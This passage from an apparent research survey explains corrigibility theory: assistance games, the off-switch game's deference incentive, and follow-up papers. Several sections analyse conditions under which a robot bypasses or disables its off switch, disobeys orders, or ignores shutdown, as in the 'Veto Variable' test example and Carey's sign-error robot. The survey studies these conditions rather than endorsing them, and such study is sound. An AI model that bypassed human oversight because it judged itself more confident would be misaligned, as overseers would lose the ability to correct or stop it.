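He proves that this works in a one-round version of the off-switch game in which neither side sees the full situation. The assistant can disable the switch and act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve or refuse. Waiting scores +1 on deference, and the other two options score −1.

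The ranking is lexicographic, so no gain on a lower item should make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi achieves this with weights. Suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task utility lies between −1 and 1. If the assistant acts without waiting, it loses 20 points on deference. Under Nayebi's bounds, it can recover at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on caution and 2 on the task, which total 19, so it waits. The assistant still maximises a single weighted sum, but it behaves differently from the agent in the impossibility result because the sum directly rewards deferring and the one-round game has no option to tamper with the reward.

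In practice, a developer would have to train each of the five scores, and training leaves errors. Nayebi proves that in the one-round game, the probability of a failure is at most a constant times the combined error in the scores and in the assistant's planning. The constant grows as the margins between the weights shrink, so a margin of 1 point, as in this example, gives a weak guarantee. He extends the bound to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, the case that POST leaves open. He also shows that if an attacker can modify the agent freely, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever stop being corrigible, though it is still possible to check this over a limited period.

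An assistant that always defers can still do harm if the human approves harmful actions. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to people guarantees the other, and that his design delivers both only under two further assumptions. Shutting down must not itself be harmful on average, and the human must switch the assistant off whenever that is the better choice given the available information.

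## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: a robot that must learn what the human wants

Utility indifference, POST and Nayebi's ranked scores all start with an agent that has a goal, and add something to stop that goal from making it resist shutdown. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) instead describes a robot whose payoff is the human's reward, but which doesn't know at the start what the human wants.

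Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function that would make someone's observed behaviour optimal, or nearly so. A household robot could watch its owner and infer that she wants coffee in the morning. They saw two problems with this approach. A robot that adopted the inferred reward function would try to get coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by making its objective the owner's reward instead. The harder problem is that IRL treats the owner as an expert who acts as if nobody were watching. An owner who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is.

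### The definition

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, now usually called an assistance game, is an MDP with two players and a shared reward function. The table lists its parts, using the paper's example of a human and a robot who make office supplies.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | How many paperclips and staples there are, and which round it is |
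| A^H | The human's actions | Make 2 paperclips, 2 staples, or 1 of each |
| A^R | The robot's actions | Make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each |
| T | Probabilities of the next state, given the present state and both actions | Each action adds the items to the stock |
| R and θ | A reward function with a hidden parameter θ (theta), which only the human sees | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
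| P₀ | A prior, the probabilities of each starting state and θ, which both players know | Every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely |
| γ | The discount rate | Taken as 1 here |

θ is drawn at random once, at the start. At each step both players see the state, act, earn the same reward and see what the other did. In the office example, the human acts alone in the first round and the robot acts alone in the second. Because the players share a reward, the human has an incentive to teach and the robot to learn, even though neither activity is rewarded directly.

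### The two main theorems

Games in which several agents hold different private information are extremely hard to solve in general, because each agent may have to reason about everything the others have seen. In a CIRL game, the human's only private information is θ. The proof of the first theorem uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. The coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "make two staples if θ is below a third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and otherwise one of each".

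The coordinator is then a single agent in a POMDP, and for any pair of policies in the game it has a policy that earns the same reward. The POMDP has one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a value of θ, so 100 world states and 5 values of θ give 500 hidden states. The players can therefore play optimally even if the robot acts only on the current world state and its belief about θ.

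The other theorem concerns teaching. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert working alone would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. A robot that expects expert behaviour learns from this only that θ is below 0.5. Since it will learn nothing more, it acts on 0.25, the average of the values still possible, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9.

If the human makes one of each instead, she gets 1, which is 0.02 less. An expert would do this only if θ were 0.5, so the robot concludes that it is and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 46.92 to 51. One of each is the better demonstration whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. So acting as an expert is not always the best way to teach the robot, even when the robot expects an expert. The proof is this single example, so it shows that such games exist but not how common they are.

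The paper's experiment tested the same idea on a grid map. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of each run. The robot then started from a random cell and had to collect reward by itself. Each cell's reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, and the robot estimated the weights with a standard IRL algorithm. The researchers drew 500 sets of weights and compared two kinds of simulated human on each, an expert and a teacher. In the paper's illustration, the expert went straight to the better of two good areas and stayed there, while the teacher gave up some reward to visit both.

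After the teacher's demonstrations, the robot did better on all three measures: the reward it lost by not knowing the true weights, the error in its estimated rewards, and the difference between the routes implied by the true and estimated rewards (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 throughout). Teaching worked best when the robot expected a slightly erratic human. A robot that expects perfect behavior can't tell apart two reward functions that have the same best route.

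### A safety worry as a learning problem

The paper opens with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose, and cites Bostrom. It treats the problem as missing information about what the human wants, which an algorithm can reduce and an experiment can measure, so a machine learning researcher could work on it without holding any view about superintelligence.

NIPS, now called NeurIPS, accepted *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and published its reviews (NIPS, 2016). Two of the four reviewers valued the model more than the theorems, which one called "quite straightforward", and another doubted two of the proofs. One reviewer requested an experiment with real data and asked whether the teaching result depended on giving the human and the robot different abilities. It does in the office example. If the robot had only the human's three options, it would gain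 nothing from learning that θ is close to 0.5, so the expert's demonstration would be good enough.

The game also leaves out part of the original worry, that a robot might end up with a goal other than the human's. Economists study how to pay employees because employees have desires of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues held that misalignment in AI, by contrast, comes entirely from the designer's inability to write down the right reward function. This is true by definition in a CIRL game, because the robot's payoff is the human's reward. The game doesn't address how to build a robot with that payoff, and the theorems would not describe a system that training left with some other goal.

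The model also assumes that the human has a reward function, knows it and never changes it. One reviewer found it strange that both players know the prior, and suggested treating the prior as the robot's own belief. The optimal pair of policies requires the players to agree on a strategy before the human sees θ, which the authors called "clearly infeasible in reality". They left the study of groups of people with competing aims for future work.

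Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), examines what happens when some of these assumptions fail. If the robot's model omits something the person cares about, the robot can keep making mistakes however long it watches. In another setting, where the human is still learning which option is best, the pair can learn as fast as possible if the human uses her actions purely as a code. But if the robot decodes them by a different rule, it can do arbitrarily badly. The outcome of the off-switch game, a small assistance game in which the human can turn the robot off, similarly depends on the robot's prior.

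### Solving small games

Reducing the game to a POMDP made it easier to solve, but it is still hard because the coordinator has to consider every rule the human might follow. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of values θ can take. If the human and the robot have three actions each, the coordinator has 27 options when θ has two possible values, and 2,187 when it has six.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly rational human with a model from cognitive science, in which she chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the action's value to the team, including what it teaches the robot, and β (beta) sets how reliably she picks the best action. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99 per cent at β = 5. The robot interprets her actions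 on the assumption that she is teaching. In a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes, at β = 5, this pair cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a pair that used ordinary IRL.

A year later, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to avoid listing the human's rules. POMDP algorithms work backwards from the end of the game, so at each step they already have the robot's planned response to each human action. Because the human knows the state and θ, the algorithm can calculate her best action for each θ directly and discard the rest, leaving only the robot's actions to search over. The same update works for an imperfect human, provided her choices depend on the values of her actions.

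With two recipes, the standard method took 4.4 seconds and the new one took 0.07. With three, they took 395 and 0.11 seconds. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one finished in under half a second.

The solutions to these larger games include signals that would make no sense if the human were cooking alone. In one of Malik's kitchens, a human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, because preparing any ingredient might mislead the robot. In a kitchen in the 2017 paper, waiting signals that the human wants soup. The human and the robot therefore need to share a convention, and there may be several possible ones. Fisac and colleagues give the example of using a blue button to request the red object, which works if both sides expect it.

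Malik and colleagues also measured how much success depends on the human's willingness to teach. When the simulated human taught, she and the robot succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, even if she made errors. When she acted as if alone, the rate fell to about 70 per cent, or 40 per cent if she made errors. A small pilot study suggested that real people do teach, though the researchers called it very preliminary.

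### AssistanceZero

Games of this size had at most about twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the video game Minecraft in which an assistant helps someone build a house but can't see the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types (including air), so there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

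The policy-gradient method PPO failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses are wrong and lose points, so it learns to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might then get more reward by preventing the human from building.

Their own algorithm separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, the system that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next action, and the search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

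Training also needs a simulated human. The researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared several models of them. In three minutes, real people finished 25 per cent of a house, a model that combined imitation with planning finished 26 per cent, and a model trained by PPO to earn as much reward as possible finished 79 per cent. The table gives results with two of the simulated humans, on houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

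| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Trained to copy an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
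| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistant that copies an expert stands in for supervised fine-tuning, an early stage in training chatbots. The researchers did not compare against full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly, because it is hard to rate a single step in Minecraft. Human players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the copying assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. The players were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed similar ones.

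To get this far, Laidlaw and colleagues simplified the 2016 game by fixing the simulated human's policy before training the best assistant for it. This makes the human part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had distinguished their model from a 2014 predecessor that also treated the human this way, which left the human with no incentive to teach.

### Theory in 2026

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who both act over many rounds and must learn to understand each other. Even with only 10 possible preferences and 5 actions per player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. Their algorithms run in reasonable time and, over many rounds, earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They also prove that no efficient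 algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

This model relaxes one of the 2016 assumptions by letting the human's preference change between rounds, but the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed in advance. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant that changes what people want. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that learning faces fundamental limits when preferences can respond to earlier play.

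*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) connects teaching to correction. In its example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.25. She puts her block at the side. An IRL robot assumes that someone who wanted the second shape would do this half the time, so it raises its estimate for the first shape to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. It still considers the second shape more likely, so it puts its block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot completes the second shape at the side. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the first shape is below one third, neither placement gets her the shape she wants.

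A robot interprets the human's move differently if it expects her to teach. It infers that a block at the side means the first shape, because she would have put the block on top to avoid confusion if she wanted the second. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning solves the game exactly when every goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by signalling. They say that solving other assistance games while the robot is running remains intractable.

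### Assistance games in conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched how to train chatbots this way. Messages would be the actions, θ would be a written description of the user's task, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Much of this is now common in research on language models. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) treats a conversation as a POMDP in which the user's goal is hidden. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) uses a similar set-up and penalises the assistant for taking up the user's time. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the assistant trains by talking to a learned simulation of a user.

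Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the assistance game to the choice between asking a question and acting. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, the right response is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and asking a question reduces the value to the user by 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.5 and asking has a value of 0.8, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong response and lose only 0.1 by doing so, the expected value of acting rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and the assistant should act.

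Existing algorithms for assistance games can't handle goals written in ordinary language, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model list the user's possible intentions, judge how well each fits the conversation, and simulate the user's replies. On a benchmark of household tasks, their method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, against 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned. A language model played the users, but the assistant used a different model to predict their replies, which makes the test harder and more realistic.

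Other researchers doubt that a fixed θ is the right description of what people want. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the hidden intent changes during the conversation as users add details, revise them or switch tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) points out that reward functions may represent human values poorly, and that optimising them may encourage power-seeking. Its coding assistant completes the text only up to the next point where the programmer has a real choice to make, without trying to infer the programmer's goal.

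## The off-switch game: why uncertainty can make a robot accept shutdown

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the off-switch game in 2017. It is an assistance game reduced to one decision, in which the robot either leaves its off switch working or gets around it. Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that the idea came partly from his group's wish to restate the shutdown problem from the 2015 corrigibility paper as an assistance game. He said it also came from his adviser Stuart Russell's conversations about existential risk with AI researchers, many of whom did not accept what the group thought was a fairly clear point about incentives.

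### The game and its payoffs

The robot is considering some action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U. The robot has only a belief about it, meaning a probability for each value U might have. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the off switch
- switch itself off
- wait, which means telling the human what it proposes and letting her either allow it or press the switch

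The robot's aim is to maximise the human's utility, so one table gives the payoff for both of them.

| Robot's choice | Human presses the switch | Human lets the robot go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Shutdown counts as 0 by convention, so U measures how much better or worse the action is than shutdown.

The robot decides whether the human gets a say because the group wanted to measure a system's incentive to avoid oversight. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that this requires giving the system an option without oversight. That option represents anything a capable machine might do to keep people away from the switch.

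The human's decision matters only if the robot waits. Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U. The deference incentive, Δ (delta), is the value of waiting minus the value of the robot's best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

E is the average over the robot's belief. Acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0, so the robot compares waiting with the larger of the two. If Δ is positive, it waits, and if Δ is negative, it bypasses the human or turns itself off.

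### Why waiting is never worse

In this game, a rational human lets the robot go ahead if U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. By Theorem 1, waiting is never worse than either alternative when the human is rational, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The proof compares the three options for each possible value of U.

1. If U is positive, the human lets the robot go ahead. Waiting yields U, which equals the value of acting and exceeds the value of switching off.
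2. If U is negative, the human presses the switch. Waiting yields 0, which equals the value of switching off and exceeds the value of acting.
3. If U is 0, all three options yield 0.
4. Waiting therefore does at least as well as each alternative for every value of U, and so it also does at least as well on average, whatever probabilities the robot assigns. This means that Δ is at least 0.
5. If the robot gives some probability to positive values, waiting beats switching off on average. If it also gives some probability to negative values, waiting beats acting on average. Δ is then greater than 0.

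Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the human stops the action in the bad case. The difference, Δ, is 2, the expected loss she prevents (0.1 × 20).

The proof doesn't depend on how confident the robot is. A robot that is 99.9 per cent sure of +10 still gains by waiting, but only by 0.02.

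*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells a similar example from Russell with a range of values. Rob, a digital assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice agrees with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

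### The parallel with free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that their off-switch result is analogous to an older theorem in decision theory. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility should always prefer to gather and use free evidence before deciding. According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated Good in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson had published an early forerunner of the argument in 1931.

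The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a short version of the proof. An agent that decides before seeing the evidence must choose one action for all possible results, so it can get at most the highest average payoff that any single action offers. If it looks at the evidence first, it can choose the best action for each result and get the average of those best payoffs. This average can't be lower, since the agent could always ignore the evidence and do what it would have done anyway.

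In the example with +10 and −20, a robot that must decide now does best by acting, which yields 7 on average. If it could first learn whether the action is good without losing any utility, it would act in the good case and switch off in the bad one, which yields 9 on average. These figures match the earlier ones because a rational human's decision reveals whether U is positive or negative, which is all the robot needs to know to choose well.

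But a robot that gathers evidence still makes the decision itself, while a robot that waits lets the human decide. This difference matters only if the human might be wrong, because a rational human chooses what the robot would choose if it knew U. Neth bases some of his counterexamples on this difference.

### A human who chooses at random

The theorem no longer holds if the human's decision does not depend on U. Suppose she lets the robot go ahead with a fixed probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth *p* × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching off, worth 0. Acting is better than waiting if E[U] is positive and *p* is below 1, and switching off is better if E[U] is negative and *p* is above 0.

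In the worked example, a rational human lets the robot go ahead 90 per cent of the time. If she instead chose at random, still letting it go ahead 90 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and the robot would do better by acting without waiting, which is worth 7. She would press the switch as often as the rational human, but usually when the action was good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning. They argue that the 2015 corrigibility paper in effect studied this version of the game, because the probability of a button press did not depend on whether the agent was doing something bad. That would explain why the paper's best result was utility indifference. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that indifference is the answer for an agent that will never get more information about utility. He said that which of the two results applies to future systems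 depends on what those systems believe.

### A human who makes mistakes

Real people are neither perfectly rational nor random. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. In the worked example, waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 20 = 9 − 11*e*

Acting is still worth 7, so the robot waits only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Above that rate, her mistakes lose more value than her veto saves.

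This limit depends heavily on the robot's confidence. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20, and only the probability that the action is good changes.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, with no errors | Δ, with no errors | Error rate at which deference ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −5 | 5 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
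| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

At a probability of two thirds, acting and switching off are equally good, so the robot gains by consulting anyone who is right more than half the time. At 0.50, the robot's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, and it does so if the human errs more than a third of the time. In the last row, the robot is certain of +10. Waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *e*), so the robot stops deferring if the error rate *e* is above zero.

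Corollary 1 in the paper generalises the last row. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. When U is positive, Δ equals −U × (1 − π(U)), the loss from the times she blocks a good action. When U is negative, Δ equals U × π(U), the loss from the times she allows a bad one. In both cases Δ is at most 0, and it reaches 0, where waiting ties with the best alternative, only if she always chooses correctly.

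Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't find this surprising, because a robot that knows exactly what it should do, and is as capable as the human, ought to prevent her mistakes. They add that knowing U takes more than knowing someone's preferences. A robot that understood perfectly what she wanted could lack some fact about the world and choose something she knows would be disastrous, so it would still need an off switch.

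*The AI Off-Switch Problem as a Signalling Game* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. The human sends a signal about her preferences, and the robot uses machine learning to estimate her utilities from it. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper therefore warns against building AI systems on learning methods that do not account for their own uncertainty.

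In some cases the robot should refuse to defer. The 2017 paper describes a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and says it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong with the driving. The concern is the passenger's limited reasoning, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. In his interview with AXRP, Hadfield-Menell extended the point to competent adults. Someone who has to stop what they are doing and work out how to drive may well do worse at first than the car would by following its best guess.

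### Bell-curve beliefs and a noisily rational human

A fixed error rate is a crude model, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their own analysis, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Its mean μ is the robot's best guess, and its standard deviation σ measures how unsure the robot is.

With a rational human, Δ grows as the robot becomes less sure. For a mean of 1, Δ is about 0.004 when σ is 0.5, 0.08 when σ is 1, and 0.40 when σ is 2. Δ shrinks as the robot's best guess moves away from zero. Doubling the mean to 2 while σ stays at 1 reduces Δ from 0.08 to 0.008. A mean of −1 gives the same Δ as a mean of 1, because the robot then compares waiting with switching off rather than with acting.

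They then make the human noisily rational, with

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β (beta) means more mistakes here, the opposite of its meaning in Fisac's kitchen experiments. If β is 1, she chooses wrongly 27 per cent of the time when U is 1 or −1, but only about once in 22,000 times when U is 10 or −10.

Theorem 2 gives the robot's incentive under these assumptions:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

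π′(U) is the slope of π, or how quickly the human becomes more willing to let the robot go ahead as the action gets better. C is a correction, in which she overrides the robot's best guess, and Pr(C) is its probability. The term |μ| × Pr(C) is what corrections would cost if they struck at random, like lightning. The term σ² × E[π′(U)] is what the robot gains because they don't.

The proof uses a standard identity for normal distributions, E[U × f(U)] = μ × E[f(U)] + σ² × E[f′(U)]. Substituting π for f gives the value of waiting, and subtracting the value of the best alternative gives the theorem. Waiting can therefore be strictly better than the best alternative only if the human is, on average, more likely to allow better actions.

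The figures below are for a mean of 1 and a β of 1.

| Robot's uncertainty, σ | Gain from informed corrections | Cost if corrections were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 0.387 | 0.604 |

The human is the same in both rows, and so is the robot's best guess, but the more confident robot bypasses her while the less confident one waits. This is partly because this human errs mainly when the stakes are small, and the more confident robot expects them to be small.

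Gaussian beliefs and this formula for human error simplify the algebra, but the basic approach doesn't require them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows how to find the robot's best choice for other beliefs and other kinds of human irrationality.

### The cost of too much uncertainty

Since Δ rises with σ, a designer might try to make the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in a hypothetical case where a designer builds robots for customers with varying tastes. The designer knows from market research how U varies among customers, and each robot gets a noisy observation of what its customer wants. The designer can keep the robot unsure by programming it to treat this observation as less reliable than it is.

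The robot's incentive to wait grew with its uncertainty. But its average value to customers was highest when its uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior, the uncertainty left after weighing the market research and the observation correctly. Any uncertainty beyond that strengthened the incentive to wait but made the robot less useful.

The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. Suppose only one of ten plans is good, worth 10 to the customer, and the other nine are harmful. The robot proposes one plan, which the customer allows or blocks. A robot that uses its evidence and picks the good plan nine times in ten is worth 9. A robot that ignores its evidence picks at random and is worth 1, because a perfectly rational customer blocks the harmful plans it proposes nine times in ten. With only two plans, ignoring the evidence would reduce the robot's value from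 9 to 5.

The customer's veto keeps her safe in all these cases, but the robot doesn't learn from it what to propose instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that giving an AI system a reason to accept oversight is probably harder when its decisions are more complex.

### What the authors concluded for design

According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a cooperative robot has an incentive to defer to a human because it is uncertain about what she wants and believes she is good at acting on her preferences. They advise designers to represent this uncertainty accurately, because people will find it hard to correct a robot that is overconfident about the value of its actions, and an underconfident one will not get much done.

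Russell made this part of a broader proposal. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he recommends that a machine's only objective be to satisfy human preferences, and that it start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. In his view, such machines differ from today's standard model because information about preferences keeps flowing from people to the machine while it runs. He also writes that such a robot will in general defer to human control. This is a stronger claim than the 2017 paper proved, since that paper's analysis includes robots that should not defer.

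Hadfield-Menell was more cautious. He told AXRP that assistance games are primarily a tool for analysis, and that building the AI systems of 2021 as solutions to such games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk. He thought a system capable enough to be a threat would need to track its uncertainty about human goals much better than existing methods could. He saw this as a reason to invest heavily in estimating uncertainty, especially about utilities.

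An important limitation noted in the 2017 paper is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U in the game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) emphasises that a robot with other sources might prefer to disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the worked example, suppose the human errs 10 per cent of the time, so that waiting is worth 7.9, and the robot could run a test that lowers utility by 0.5 but shows whether the action is good. Disabling the switch and running the test is worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, so a robot that cares only about the human's utility would do that.

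## When a robot stops deferring: the assumptions behind the off-switch result

A robot that disables its switch to run a test first still aims only at the human's utility. It bypasses her because the test gives it another source of information, whereas the off-switch result assumes she is its only one. Other researchers have relaxed most of the remaining assumptions, usually one at a time, and found more cases in which a well-meaning robot stops deferring.

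A single condition explains many of these cases. Suppose the robot expects its action to be good, so its best alternative to waiting is to act. The formula for the deference incentive then reduces to

Δ = −Pr(press) × E[U | press]

where E[U | press] is the value the robot would expect from the action after seeing the human press the switch. Waiting and acting have the same result whenever she would let the robot go ahead, so only the presses count. The robot bypasses her if it would still expect the action to be good after she pressed the switch. A rational human who knows U presses the switch only on bad actions, so the robot has no such reason to bypass her. When one of the assumptions fails, the robot may have another explanation for the press.

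### Human mistakes and the price of obedience

The most obvious explanation is that she made a mistake. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, the robot needs only five numbers to decide, whatever it believes about U and however the human errs: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each case. Acting is better than waiting if

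Pr(good) × Pr(she blocks a good action) × average gain > Pr(bad) × Pr(she blocks a bad action) × average loss

(The printed theorem has an error in one term, and this condition follows from the version in its proof.)

In the earlier example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. An overcautious human blocks every bad action but also a quarter of the good ones. Her needless vetoes lower the expected value by 0.9 × 0.25 × 10 = 2.25 and her useful ones raise it by only 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the robot bypasses her. A permissive human never blocks a good action and catches only a quarter of the bad ones. Her vetoes can only help, raising the expected value by 0.1 × 0.25 × 20 = 0.5, so the robot waits. A confident robot therefore bypasses humans because of their needless vetoes, and will still defer to one who misses most of the bad actions.

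*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* objects that this model artificially treats an irrational human as minimising her own utility. But when she has only two options, choosing wrongly is the same as minimising utility, so the objection doesn't affect the calculation. The paper also points out that the robot in this model never learns what the human wants.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that does learn. The human gives it an order in each round, and the robot decides whether to follow it. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a robot that waits has to accept the human's decision. The learning robot uses all her orders so far to estimate her preferences, then takes the action that is best according to that estimate. Milli and colleagues measured its obedience, the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy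 advantage, how much more reward it earns than a robot that follows every order.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if the robot's model of the human is correct, the best policy never has a negative autonomy advantage, meaning that on average it serves the human at least as well as obeying every order would. The best policy is to always obey only if the human is rational. Suppose someone orders the dinner she would most enjoy 80 per cent of the time and otherwise orders a different one by mistake. An obedient robot serves the best dinner 80 per cent of the time, while a robot that has learned her tastes can serve it every time by disobeying one order in five. The less rational the human is, the more the robot eventually gains from disobeying, though it also learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

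Milli and colleagues still recommended that robots err on the side of obedience for now. A robot can do this by using the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of preferences that would make a person's orders most probable, ignoring any prior belief about what she wants. Such a robot follows her first order whenever any other robot that infers preferences would. Misjudging how error-prone she is also doesn't change its actions, though it can change those of the theoretically best robot.

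### A wrong model of what people want

Learning from orders fails if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. For example, a kitchen robot that represents food only by taste and price can't explain why someone with an allergy keeps refusing peanuts, so it may treat her refusals as mistakes. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes earned less reward than an obedient robot would. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but eventually earned as much reward as possible. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

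They also proposed a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen to follow that order if it had seen no others. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate should nearly always pass. If it often fails, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this raised the reward of robots whose models were missing features and didn't reduce the long-run reward of the others.

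Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that such a test helps only if the rest of the robot works. He imagined a robot whose software records a good action and a bad one as the same action, but always performs the bad one. While the human repeatedly chooses the good action, the robot predicts her choices perfectly and passes the test. It then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the robot ignores every later order to shut down.

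His main example is a sign error. A robot can choose a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, and the robot calculates 2 or 54. It then prefers the risky plan whatever θ is, so no order changes its choice. In half of these cases, or 5 per cent of all games, θ is 1 and the human loses 50. Even if everything goes as well as possible in the other 95 per cent, the average result is −1.05.

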